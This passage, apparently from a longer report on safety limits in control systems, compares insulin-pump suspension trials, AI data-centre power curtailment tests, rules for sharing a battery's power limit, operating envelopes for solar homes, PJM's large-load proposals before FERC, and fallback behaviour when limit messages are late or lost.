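A group at the University of Virginia scales the continuous dose according to the risk of hypoglycaemia. Vettoretti and Facchinetti (2019), in *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, give the formula:

reduced dose = normal dose × 1 ÷ (1 + Γ*R*)

*R* is a risk score that rises as glucose falls, and Γ sets how strongly the pump reacts. If Γ is 1 and the normal dose is 1 unit an hour, the pump delivers:

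| Risk *R* | Share of the normal dose | Insulin (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.2 |

If Γ were 2, the dose at a risk of 1 would fall to a third instead of a half. The formula never reduces the dose to zero, whereas most tested systems stop the pump. But Vettoretti and Facchinetti note that the original version cuts the dose so steeply that it may have much the same effect as switching the pump off.

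The simplest version uses the average glucose of the last 15 minutes and acts only if glucose is below 120 mg/dl and falling. A second version predicts glucose 15 minutes ahead. The group also built a safety module that supervises a separate program that adjusts the dose. The module uses a Γ of 1, predicts glucose 17 minutes ahead and allows for earlier insulin that is still active. It works more like an override than self-restriction, because it scales down the dose instead of making the other program plan a new one.

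Earlier insulin doses matter because they can't be taken back. In one study, blood insulin levels peaked an hour after the injection. The battery has a milder form of this problem if its cells keep warming for four minutes after the power drops.

In simulations where the continuous dose was too high, 59% of virtual patients had hypoglycaemia without the algorithm. The simplest version reduced this to 26%, and the predictive one to 7%. When the virtual patients took a large dose for a meal and then didn't eat, the simplest version prevented none of the episodes, and the predictive version prevented 32 of 90. Reducing later doses was therefore not enough after a large overdose, but almost all the patients avoided hypoglycaemia when the system also advised them to eat sugar.

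By 2019, clinical trials had tested this scaling only as part of a complete system that also adjusted the dose in other ways.

### What happened overnight

The trials in patients give better evidence for stopping the pump completely. In 2013, Buckingham and colleagues tested an algorithm at home that stopped the continuous dose when it predicted low glucose within 70 minutes. It prevented some hypoglycaemia, but patients woke up with much higher glucose. The researchers then shortened the forecast to 30 minutes and made other changes. Vettoretti and Facchinetti report these results:

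| Forecast | Nights with hypoglycaemia, algorithm (%) | Nights with hypoglycaemia, control (%) | Average morning glucose, algorithm (mg/dl) | Average morning glucose, control (mg/dl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 19 | 26 | 158 | 125 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 30 | 144 | 133 |

The revised algorithm did better on both measures despite its shorter forecast, which might have been expected to prevent less hypoglycaemia because insulin acts slowly. Hypoglycaemia was 14 percentage points less common than on control nights, compared with 7 points for the earlier version, and the increase in morning glucose shrank from 33 to 11 mg/dl.

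The shorter forecast probably explains only part of the improvement. The revised algorithm also didn't stop the pump when glucose was above 230 mg/dl. It ignored sudden drops of 40 mg/dl or more, which can occur when a sleeping patient lies on the sensor, and it restarted the insulin as soon as glucose began to rise. A trial that changed only the forecast could isolate its effect.

A larger trial then tested the revised algorithm for 42 nights in 127 people aged 4 and older. Among those older than 14, glucose fell below 60 mg/dl on 21% of nights with the algorithm and 33% without it. But morning glucose exceeded 180 mg/dl after 27% of nights with the algorithm and 21% without it. Among 11- to 14-year-olds, it did so after 42% of nights with the algorithm and 32% without it. A safety controller that measured only hypoglycaemia would not detect this increase in high morning glucose. The researchers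 observed no serious adverse events.

Patients often cancelled the restriction. Early commercial pumps stopped the insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell below a threshold. In user data, about half of these stops lasted five minutes or less, and only a tenth lasted the full two hours. Many patients probably preferred to eat something and restart the pump. Users cancelled only about a third of the stops on a later model, which predicted low glucose and restarted the insulin automatically. Laboratory performance is therefore a poor guide to a safety function's benefit if people find it too cautious and can switch it off.

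### A complete insulin system

Newer pumps also raise the dose when glucose is high. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (Rateb, Salah and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials of one such system, Control-IQ. Patients with Control-IQ had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl for 11.75 percentage points more of the day than patients with other treatments, or about 2 hours and 50 minutes. The gain was 19.29 points at night and 9.56 during the day.

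Time below 70 mg/dl fell by 0.42 percentage points, or about six minutes a day. The reduction was statistically significant at night but not during the day. Time below 54 mg/dl, a more dangerous level, did not differ significantly.

These trials test the whole product, so they can't show the effect of its safety module alone. Most of the benefit has little to do with reducing insulin, since nearly all of the extra time in the healthy range came from a 10.79-point drop in time above 180 mg/dl. Some patients in the comparison groups used pumps that could already stop insulin automatically, so the trials may understate the benefit of that function.

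Rateb and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from moderate to very low, depending on the outcome, and judged two of the seven trials to be at high risk of bias. Still, a system that can raise or lower the dose has an advantage over one that can only lower it, because if it cuts the insulin too much at two in the morning, it can give more before breakfast.

### From a grid request to a slower job

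For a data centre, the danger is a power shortage on the electricity grid, which may force the grid operator to disconnect customers. A large data centre can reduce this risk by using less power for a few hours. Many AI jobs can wait, since training a model can take days or weeks, but a chatbot's users expect an answer at once.

Emerald Conductor, software from the American company Emerald AI, converts a grid request into changes to individual jobs. A request specifies how much power to save, when to start, how long to continue, and how quickly to reduce and restore the power. For a cluster that uses 130 kW, a request to cut power by 30% means a target of 91 kW.

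The software then predicts how each job would respond to less power. It can limit the power of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations, which slows their jobs down. It can give a job fewer processors, or pause it completely after saving its progress. Users decide in advance how much delay each job can tolerate. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, used four levels, measured by average speed over three to six hours:

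| Level | Largest permitted slowdown (%) |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | 0 |
| Flex 1 | 10 |
| Flex 2 | 25 |
| Flex 3 | 50 |

This is self-restriction in the full sense, because the software itself looks for the least harmful way to meet the grid operator's limit. It must also keep each job's slowdown within the permitted amount, so it may have no way to meet a large request. If every job were at Flex 0, for example, it couldn't save any power without breaking a promise to a user.

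### The trials in Phoenix and London

Colangelo and colleagues tested the software in May 2025 on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days when local electricity demand was near its peak, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours. It reduced the power over 15 minutes and restored it just as gradually, without exceeding its earlier level to catch up on work. The researchers also re-enacted a 2020 emergency in California by cutting power by 15% and then by another 10%.

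Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total, the cluster met the power target every time, and every job stayed within its permitted slowdown. The cuts could still slow jobs considerably, because many of the training jobs were allowed to lose half their speed.

The mix of jobs determines how hard such a cut is. In one of the four mixes, jobs that could not slow down at all used 14 of the 32 servers. If every server drew the same power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the total by 25%. A data centre used mainly to answer users' questions could save much less power.

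The Phoenix test was also easier than normal operation in one respect, because the researchers had measured in advance how each job responded to less power. The software used these measurements to choose its actions, and its predictions of the cluster's power use were off by about 4.5%.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a London test in which the software had less help. For five days, 96 newer GPUs ran a changing mix of jobs, and the software had no information about when jobs would start or finish. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without notice. These contained more than 200 separate targets for power and its rate of change, and the cluster met them all.

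In one test, based on a lightning strike that hit the British grid in 2019, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others, it cut its power by 40% in about a minute. The longest cuts, of 10% to 40%, lasted ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed throughout, while the software slowed or postponed less important ones.

The team also tried moving work between two clusters of 80 GPUs each, in Virginia and Chicago. They limited the power in Virginia for three hours, and a program that distributes requests sent some of the work to Chicago. The requests came from a testing tool, but real users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW, so moving the work helps only if the grid there has power to spare.

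Emerald AI led all of these trials and employs 10 of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors and 13 of the later paper's 18. The others work for NVIDIA, Oracle, EPRI and two electricity companies. Neither paper names a funder. Both papers recommend giving flexible data centres grid connections sooner, which could benefit several of these companies. The London results are more convincing because National Grid and EPRI chose the requests, but a trial by researchers without a commercial interest would be stronger evidence.

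The test's small size is another limitation. The London cluster used 130 kW, about an eighth of what the example battery can deliver, while large AI data centres can use hundreds of megawatts. At that scale, the software would have to coordinate thousands of GPUs with the cooling and the building's electrical equipment. Williams and colleagues describe this as a remaining challenge.

### How the evidence compares

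| | Fusion: vertical instability | Insulin: stopping the pump overnight | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to risk | The shape controller gets a new target | The pump stops the continuous dose | The software slows, pauses or moves jobs |
| Compared with | Shots without the controller | Nights without the algorithm | The power that the grid partner requested |
| Harm measured | Loss of control of the plasma | Low blood glucose | None |
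| Main cost | Less vertical stretching | Higher morning glucose | Slower or postponed jobs |

The insulin trials provide the best evidence that reacting to a risk estimate reduces actual harm. They measured harm over many nights with the algorithm and many without it. The fusion experiments also compared shots with and without control, but there were few shots, and the researchers had deliberately made many of them unstable. The data-centre trials measured only whether the cluster followed commands. They couldn't show whether blackouts would become less likely, because a cluster of this size can't noticeably affect a national grid.

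For self-restriction, the order is almost reversed. A pump that stops makes no new plan, and DIII-D's shape controller follows the target it receives. The data-centre software makes its own plans, and it used its data about the jobs to protect the important ones. However, neither data-centre paper compares this with an equal power cap on every GPU. Such a comparison would show how much users gain when the optimiser decides how to meet the limit.

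## Who sets the limit and how it is divided among several systems

In the Phoenix trial, one program divided the reduced power among jobs whose users had already agreed to certain delays. The battery's two programs may belong to different companies with no such agreement. When the cells are at 50 °C, the safety controller allows 500 kW but the programs request 1,000 kW, so somebody has to decide which gets less.

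### Ways to share 500 kW

The table compares the usual rules. Trading still requests 600 kW and earns 60 euros per megawatt-hour, while charging requests 400 kW and earns 150 euros.

| Rule | Trading (kW) | Charging (kW) | Joint income (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250 | 250 | 52.50 |
| In proportion to requests | 300 | 200 | 48 |
| Priority for trading | 500 | 0 | 30 |
| Priority for charging | 100 | 400 | 66 |
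| By value | 100 | 400 | 66 |

Proportional shares cut each program's request by half, which looks fair. Here they earn less than equal shares only because the program with the less valuable work made the larger request. If the requests were swapped, proportional shares would earn 57 euros, more than equal shares would earn.

Priority for charging and sharing by value give the same result until prices change. If the trading price rises to 250 euros, sharing by value gives all 500 kW to trading and none to the cars. Priority for charging still gives the cars 400 kW, which lowers the joint income from 125 to 85 euros an hour. That loss may be acceptable if the cars are ambulances.

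Designers can also combine rules, for example by guaranteeing each program at least 150 kW and giving the rest to the more valuable work. Trading then gets 150 kW and charging gets 350 kW. Together they earn 61.50 euros, and the cars keep at least 150 kW whatever the trading price.

The rules also require different information. The coordinator (the component that divides the limit) only has to count the programs to give them equal shares, although it should pass on any power that one of them can't use. Sharing by value requires both companies to disclose what their work earns, which they may want to keep secret.

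### Raising a price until the total fits

With a price, the coordinator can favour valuable work without asking what the work earns. It announces a surcharge, each program replies with the power it would still want, and the coordinator adjusts the surcharge:

new price = max(0, old price + *k* × (total request − limit))

The constant *k* sets the size of each adjustment. The rule has the same form as the one that updates the penalty in Lagrangian training.

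In the example, a price of 60 euros per megawatt-hour is consistent with the best split, but at that price the trading system earns the same whatever amount it takes, so the coordinator also has to tell it to take 100 kW.

A price works better when a program's uses of power differ in value. Suppose the trading program now has many buyers, the best of whom pays 60 euros and the worst almost nothing. For each euro of surcharge, it drops the least profitable sales and requests 10 kW less. If *k* is 0.05, the first rounds are:

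| Round | Price (euros per megawatt-hour) | Trading (kW) | Charging (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 350 | 400 | 750 |
| 3 | 37.50 | 225 | 400 | 625 |
| 4 | 43.75 | 162.50 | 400 | 562.50 |

The excess halves in each round, and the price approaches 50 euros. But if each round takes a minute and the programs act on every price, the battery is above its limit the whole time. Without cooling, the cells warm by 2.9 degrees in these four minutes, instead of the 2 degrees that 500 kW would cause. By then the safe limit has fallen to about 200 kW, so the price is still approaching a level at which the total power is no longer safe.

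Larger adjustments don't necessarily help. With *k* at 0.2, the price ends up jumping between 40 and 60 euros, and the total between 600 and 400 kW.

The programs can avoid this by finishing the negotiation before any of them acts on it. They can exchange prices and requests in seconds, while each stays within a share already known to be safe. Since the total requested starts above the limit and falls toward it, the coordinator can aim for 490 kW and stop as soon as the total drops below 500 kW, which takes six adjustments. It then sends each program a binding share in kilowatts.

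If the surcharge is real money, a company that both set the limit and kept the money would profit from declaring the battery more dangerous than it is. In the original example, with a limit of 500 kW and a price of 60 euros per MWh, the programs pay 30 euros an hour. If the limit were 390 kW, the price would rise to 150 euros per MWh and they would pay 58.50 euros an hour.

### Operating envelopes for homes

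Electricity networks already divide a limit among thousands of optimisers. Homes with solar panels and batteries can overload a local transformer or push the voltage out of its permitted range. Several Australian network companies therefore capped each home's export at 5 kW, according to *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (Mishra, Hota and colleagues, 2026). This fixed cap wastes capacity in most hours, so an operating envelope replaces it with limits that the grid operator recalculates every few minutes. Early forms appeared in Great Britain and Ireland, and companies such as SA Power Networks now offer flexible export limits in Australia.

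The operator's calculation resembles the battery's problem, with one complication. The battery only has a total limit, but on a power line it also matters where each customer is. In a basic version, the operator solves:

maximise the sum of all customers' extra power, subject to

- power through the transformer ≤ its rating
- voltage at every customer within the permitted range
- each customer's power within what their equipment can do

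It does this once for drawing power and once for feeding it in, using current measurements and forecasts of uncontrollable demand. It then sends each customer the resulting limits.

In Mishra and colleagues' system, the home's optimiser plans before and after this calculation. First it forecasts the home's solar output and consumption, plans the cheapest exchange with the grid (counting battery wear) and reports the planned exchange. After receiving its limits, it plans again using the actual sunshine and consumption. It can charge or discharge the battery, buy or sell electricity, reduce the solar output or switch something off. The operator controls none of this equipment and only requires the home's total exchange to stay within the limits.

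Similarly, a company that manages a fleet of home batteries or cars can choose which ones to charge first if the operator gives it a single limit for the whole fleet.

### Who gets the capacity

Maximising total power can produce very odd shares. An example comes from de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*. Two customers are on one line, the first near the transformer and the second farther away. The transformer is the bottleneck. Three calculations gave these limits:

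| Calculation | Extra draw, near (kW) | Extra draw, far (kW) | Feed-in, near (kW) | Feed-in, far (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line losses ignored, researchers' own algorithm | 10 | 0 | 29.2 | 0 |
| Line losses ignored, standard optimiser | 3.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| Line losses included | 9.1 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 |

If the calculation ignores losses, every split of the 10 kW is equally good, so the software picks one arbitrarily. The shares changed completely when the researchers switched the standard optimiser to another solution method. A customer could therefore lose all permission to export because of a software setting. Equal shares would not reduce the total in this case.

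When the calculation includes losses, it allocates all the feed-in to the far customer. Power from there travels through a longer stretch of cable to the transformer, so more of it is lost as heat. Because less of it arrives, the customers can feed in 30.8 kW instead of 29.2 kW. Choosing the customer with the highest losses is correct under the stated objective, which counts the power fed in regardless of how much of it is useful.

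The result reverses when voltage is the bottleneck. With a much larger transformer, all three calculations gave everything to the near customer, and the total fell by about half when only the far customer could take part. De Carvalho and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to customers at the end of a line could make the shares less fair where the transformer is usually the bottleneck, even though many people assume these customers are always at a disadvantage. An operator should therefore check whether voltage or the transformer is the bottleneck before adjusting the shares.

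### Ranges and joint limits

Many existing methods never allow a home more than it reported. If a home plans to export 3 kW and the clouds clear, it may have to waste the extra solar power even though the line has room. Mishra and colleagues instead give each home a range, with a middle value *x* and a margin β on either side:

lower limit = *x* − β, upper limit = *x* + β

The calculation favors values of *x* close to the home's reported plan and large values of β, but it must keep the network safe whatever the homes do within their ranges. For each line and each voltage, it therefore assumes that every home is at the end of its range that is worst for that line or voltage.

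In a simulated Australian network with 34 homes, these ranges reduced wasted solar power, unmet demand and total costs compared with limits without such a margin. But when the researchers favoured wide ranges too strongly, homes near the transformer got more freedom and some at the ends of lines got very little. They chose a more cautious setting for their main tests. The operator can also give extra weight to homes at the ends of lines, which again means deciding who deserves the capacity.

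Independent ranges also waste capacity, because the operator must set them so that every combination is safe. On the battery, independent limits of 250 kW each are safe, but trading can't use more than 250 kW even when no cars are plugged in. If the programs exchange their planned power use, they can follow a joint limit of 500 kW, and trading can use whatever power the cars don't use.

*Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (Jalilian, Deka and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such coordination could widen the permitted range of power. Customers who coordinate through a company get a joint limit, and the others keep their own ranges. The network must be safe for every combination that these limits permit. On a standard European test network, coordinating 30% of the customers widened the total permitted range by about 25%. On a larger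 network with 124 customer connections, coordinating 20 customers widened it by about 43%.

These results come from simulations, and the gain depends on the coordinated customers keeping to their joint limit. If messages between the battery's programs fail, for example, each might draw 400 kW as if the other were using little power. Each program would then need its own independent limit to fall back on.

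### How overstating demand pays

Proportional shares reward exaggeration. If the trading program reports that it needs 1,600 kW instead of 600, its share of the 500 kW rises from 300 to 400 kW. It earns 6 euros more an hour, while the cars lose 15. The charging company could exaggerate in response, and after a few rounds the requests would contain little information about what anyone needs.

Sharing by value has the same weakness if nobody checks the values. The trading company could claim to earn 160 euros per megawatt-hour and take all 500 kW from the cars. Priority rules encourage companies to describe their work as urgent. With equal shares, a program that already wants more than its share can't gain by asking for even more.

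Mishra and colleagues warn of the same incentive in homes. If the operator never lets a home export more than it reported, the home has a reason to over-report in case the sun comes out. A range that extends above the reported value weakens this incentive but probably doesn't remove it. The calculation still centres the range as close to the report as it can, so a home that reports a larger export may get a higher upper limit.

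Making companies pay for what they request is a stronger remedy. If the trading program had to pay the 160 euros it claimed, it would pay 80 euros an hour for power that earned it 30. Ohio's regulators approved a similar rule for data centres in July 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026), new data centres above 25 MW that connect to the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

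This makes deliberate exaggeration expensive, but it also penalises honest mistakes. A small company may also find it harder than a large one to commit to 12 years of payments.

A price can also encourage companies to understate their demand. In the example with many buyers, trading ends up with 100 kW at a price of 50 euros and pays 5 euros an hour. If it had requested only 100 kW from the start, the total would have fitted at a price of zero and it would have paid nothing. This wouldn't harm the battery or the cars, which would still get their 400 kW, but whoever collects the surcharge would lose that income.

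### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

Even a fair rule has no effect unless somebody has the authority to impose it. PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., ran into this problem in 2026. Its July auction for future generating capacity left it 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliability, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres.

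That summer, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve a priority rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*, the rule would cover new sites of 50 MW or more that connected without their own generation or another secured supply by June 2027. In a shortage, these sites would have to reduce their use, in return for an hourly payment, before PJM called on the customers it already pays to do so. Existing data centres of any size would be exempt.

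In September 2025, PJM withdrew a similar plan for mandatory curtailment of certain large loads after strong opposition, according to a newsletter from the trade association Advanced Energy United. Under the 2026 plan, PJM would still have had to rely on utilities and state governments to disconnect a data centre.

FERC rejected the curtailment plan on 9 October 2026, for reasons quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. American law leaves retail electricity service to the states, and most of the data centres would be retail customers. FERC found that the plan appeared to place obligations directly on these customers, to dictate which of them would lose power, and to set a retail rate through the payments. It also found that the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads.

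FERC did approve a registry of sites that use 50 MW or more, so PJM can collect data on their location, supply and planned growth. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC also rejected separate rules under which large customers would bring their own new capacity.

The decision was about who may impose the priority and did not address whether the priority is sensible. Commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do. But he wants state regulators to write that rule, and utilities to use it only after voluntary reductions have run out, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

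Pennsylvania may do so. Its utility commission voted unanimously to advance a tentative order that would put new data centres and other large users without enough secured supply among the first to lose power. CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections* reports that the commission expects to issue a final order at the end of January. If other states choose different rules, PJM will have to manage one shortage under up to 14 sets of priorities.

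FERC had separated the roles in a similar way in March 2026, when it denied a complaint by PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to have the authority to refuse large loads. As RTO Insider explains, reliability standards require PJM to work out how much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but not to fix it. PJM is therefore like a safety controller that can measure the danger and announce a total, while others decide how to divide it.

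### Binding and voluntary limits

The strongest reason for binding limits is that a grid, like a hot battery, has to stay within its total limit whether or not enough customers volunteer. Under a voluntary scheme, the operator gets only the reductions customers offer, and they may offer least when electricity is most useful to them. Responsibility is another reason, because a new data centre that connects without new supply increases the risk of blackouts for households that had no say.

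Voluntary limits make better use of what customers know about their own work. A 50 MW threshold applies equally to a data centre that is training a model, which may be able to wait until the evening, and to one that runs a hospital's records. The companies know which work can wait, and those that can reduce their power cheaply have the most reason to volunteer. Volunteers have also had time to prepare, so an order to cut power is less likely to cause damage.

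The two approaches are easier to reconcile if a company may choose whether to accept a limit but must obey it once accepted. FERC had already moved in this direction with its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, in a case about data centres and factories connected directly to power stations. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) explains that PJM must offer new kinds of grid service to customers who are willing and able to limit the power they draw under certain conditions. In a concurrence in the same dispute, Rosner argued that such customers should pay according to how much they use the grid. A company that reserved less would then pay less, which would also discourage it from overstating its needs.

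PJM filed a new plan on 16 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), large customers could connect sooner if they chose one of three services that require them to cut their power use under certain conditions. They would have to show that they can do so within five minutes of an order. A customer that failed to obey an order would face a 120-day suspension, and a second failure would end its service.

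Five minutes seems achievable for a data centre with work that can wait, since the much smaller London cluster cut its power by 40% in about a minute. The penalties should make most companies take the obligation seriously, but a suspension comes too late to reduce the load during the emergency, so the utility still needs a way to disconnect a customer that doesn't respond.

The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, so a ruling may not come until March 2027. The services are optional, which avoids one of the problems with the rejected plan. But they may attract too few customers to cover the shortage, and then the states would again have to decide who loses power first.

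The Southwest Power Pool, another American grid operator, proposes to combine a price with a binding limit. Customers who choose its new price-based service would have to stop using power whenever the local price exceeds 25 dollars per megawatt-hour. Because the contract specifies this response, the operator would not have to predict it, as it must with an ordinary price. But 25 dollars is low, so these customers could lose power often.

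The battery's owner could offer the trading company a similar contract, with a lower fee in return for giving up power first. At 50 °C, the safety controller would calculate a limit of 500 kW, and the contract would give 400 kW to the cars. The trading program could then decide which sales to make with the remaining 100 kW.

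## Late messages, lost messages and the return to normal operation

The trading program can keep to its 100 kW share only if the message arrives. The cells keep warming while the message is on its way, and a broken connection may prevent the message from arriving. The program also needs a rule for when it may use more power again once the danger has passed.

### The time budget

Five steps delay the correction of a rise in temperature: sensing, estimation, transmission, replanning and the physical response. Together, they must take less time than the danger takes to develop.

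Suppose the cells are at 50 °C with no cooling, and the programs draw 500 kW, which warms the cells by 0.5 °C a minute. The programs can cut their power by 100 kW a minute, so they need five minutes to reach zero, and the cells warm by another 1.25 degrees in that time. They must therefore start before the cells reach 53.75 °C. That leaves 7.5 minutes for the other four delays:

| Step | Longest delay |
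|---|---|
| Sensing, with one reading a minute | 1 minute |
| Estimation | 5 seconds |
| Transmission, if the programs fetch messages every five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Replanning, once a minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 7 minutes 5 seconds |

This leaves 25 seconds to spare. But if one attempt to fetch a message fails, the next attempt comes five minutes later, and the cells pass 55 °C before the programs respond. A faster calculation would hardly help. Sending each new limit immediately would be much better.

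Five minutes is a realistic interval. Under Ausgrid, Endeavour Energy, Essential Energy and Evoenergy's *Utility interconnection handbook* (2025), solar systems in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory normally fetch their limits every five minutes. Companies that manage many devices can instead subscribe to receive changes as they happen.

Calculation also causes little of the delay in the tearing-mode experiments on DIII-D. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the prediction takes 0.6 milliseconds, but the mirrors that aim the microwaves need about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma. According to the paper, its PACMAN framework is unsuitable for stopping vertical movements of the plasma, which can end in a disruption in less than a millisecond. If a danger develops faster than any message can travel, a limit has to be in place before it starts. The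 Proximity Controller keeps the growth rate of vertical movements low, so it doesn't have to catch one in progress.

Chung, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenG2G* that electronic devices on electricity grids respond in less than a second, but mechanical ones can take minutes. A data centre could respond faster than the mechanical devices. In the paper's simulations, controllers could change an AI model's power use once a second, without interrupting the service, by changing how many requests it processed together.

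### Time stamps and expiry times

A limit can be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose a message gives 50 °C and 500 kW, but is two minutes old. If the cells have kept warming by 0.5 °C a minute, they are now at 51 °C and the limit should be 400 kW. In general:

reduction in the limit = age of the message × warming rate × 100 kW per degree

To make this correction, the program needs a time stamp. The stamp should give the time of the measurement, because a controller can send a new message based on an old reading. The controller's and the program's clocks also have to agree. If the program's clock is two minutes slow, a two-minute-old message looks new. PACMAN checks the time stamps on its measurements and treats any that are too old as errors.

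An expiry time sets how long a message remains valid, and designers can calculate it from the safety margin. A margin of 100 kW covers an error of 1 °C. If the cells warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute, the message can remain valid for two minutes. If a cooling pump failure could let them warm by 3 °C a minute, the message can remain valid for only 20 seconds. Designers therefore have to decide which dangers the messages should handle and which to leave to the breaker.

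They also have to define whether a message's expiry ends a restriction or a permission. A program could treat "at most 500 kW until 14:10" as a restriction that ends at 14:10 and then request its usual 600 kW. It is safer to treat the message as permission to use 500 kW until 14:10, after which the program has to fall back on a lower limit.

Without regular messages, a program can't distinguish an unchanged limit from a failed connection. The safety controller can solve this by repeating its current limit. If it does so every 30 seconds and each message is valid for two minutes, a program can miss three messages in a row without losing its permission.

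Acknowledgements give the sender similar information. CSIP-AUS, the Australian standard for sending limits to solar panels and home batteries, requires a reply when the customer's software receives a limit, when the device starts to follow it and when the device finishes. BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer* (2025) warns that this software may run far from the house. The software reports a limit as received even if it has no contact with the device. The battery's safety controller should therefore also measure the power. If the programs still draw 1,000 kW after they have had time to respond, the breaker should open, even if they have acknowledged the limit.

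### When the messages stop

Suppose the connection fails just after the safety controller has sent a limit of 500 kW. The cells are at 50 °C and have no cooling. The programs could respond in four ways:

| Response | Power (kW) | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last limit | 500 | The cells reach 55 °C in 10 minutes |
| Move to a default limit | 200, for example | This is too much above 53 °C and needlessly little if the cells are cool |
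| Stop | 0 | The cars get no power, nor do any cooling pumps that run on the battery |
| Return to ordinary settings | 1,000 | The cells reach 55 °C in five minutes |

None of these choices is always safe. Returning to ordinary settings is clearly the worst one for the battery, but it can be reasonable for an insulin pump.

Control-IQ normally adjusts the insulin dose using a forecast of glucose 30 minutes ahead. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) explain in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* that after 20 minutes without readings, it returns to the patient's programmed insulin settings. Stopping insulin for long would make glucose rise, and keeping an unusually high dose could make it fall too far. The programmed settings avoid both extremes but can still be wrong. If the pump had stopped insulin because of a forecast of low glucose, it would start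 again without evidence that the danger had passed.

This fallback has to work well because patients may use it often. Breton and Kovatchev analysed a year of data from 9,451 users and found that, for the median user, Control-IQ set the continuous dose 94.2% of the time. That leaves about 1.4 hours a day without automatic control, from all causes.

A second layer of protection helps if it depends on fewer connections. In their protocol for a six-month trial with children and adolescents, Musolino, Allen and colleagues (2019) describe a system in which a phone calculates a new insulin rate every 10 minutes. If the phone goes out of range or the glucose readings stop, the pump returns to its programmed dose within 30 minutes. The pump also receives the readings directly and has its own rule, initially set to stop the insulin at 70 mg/dl or below. This rule works without the phone but still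 needs the sensor. Similarly, the battery's programs could read a thermometer directly and stop at 53 °C if the safety controller's messages failed.

PACMAN sends no command when an input is faulty or when two of its controllers issue conflicting commands for the same equipment. If there is a conflict, it also informs the operators. The paper concedes that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggests adding default actions, such as a controlled shutdown of the plasma.

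If the programs had two conflicting limits for the battery, they could follow the lower one. That rule wouldn't work for heating a plasma, because too little heating can also be dangerous. Sending nothing is safe only if the receivers respond safely to silence. For example, if the battery's safety controller stopped sending limits because its thermometer had failed, programs that kept the last limit would continue at 500 kW.

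### Default limits for solar homes

Electricity networks that use operating envelopes need a default limit for homes that lose contact. In South Australia, a home's export limit falls to 1.5 kW if the connection is down for an extended period, according to the Department for Energy and Mining's *Dynamic Exports* (2023).

The number comes from the network's worst case. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024) describes a choice between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW per phase (one of the live wires that supply a building) and a flexible one of 1.5 to 10 kW. The network needs a limit as low as the fixed one only in the worst conditions, so a home without contact can safely use it at any time. But the fixed limit wastes a lot of solar power. One home in the trial exported 175 kWh in four days but would have exported only 56 kWh under the fixed limit. The battery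 has no equivalent number because the only safe limit in its worst case, at 55 °C, is zero.

Loss of contact was common in the trial. The software that calculated the limits ran for 99.6% of daylight hours, and the server that sent them was available 97.8% of the time. However, the customers' devices could communicate for only 89.3% of daylight hours, partly because some had too little sun to start up in the early morning or late afternoon.

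Under CSIP-AUS, a device that loses contact with the server works through the scheduled limits it has stored, then moves to the default at a controlled rate. Its software must be able to store at least 24 of these limits. At the standard rate, a 10 kW system takes about five minutes to go from full export to 1.5 kW. BSGIP rules out sudden drops because they could cause large power swings on the network.

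The stored limits may be wrong by the time they apply, for example if the weather changes. BSGIP therefore advises grid operators to let each schedule taper towards the default. AusNet, a network company in Victoria that took part in the same trial, sent 24 hourly limits once a day. Under the CSIP-AUS rule, a home that lost contact could keep using such a schedule for most of a day.

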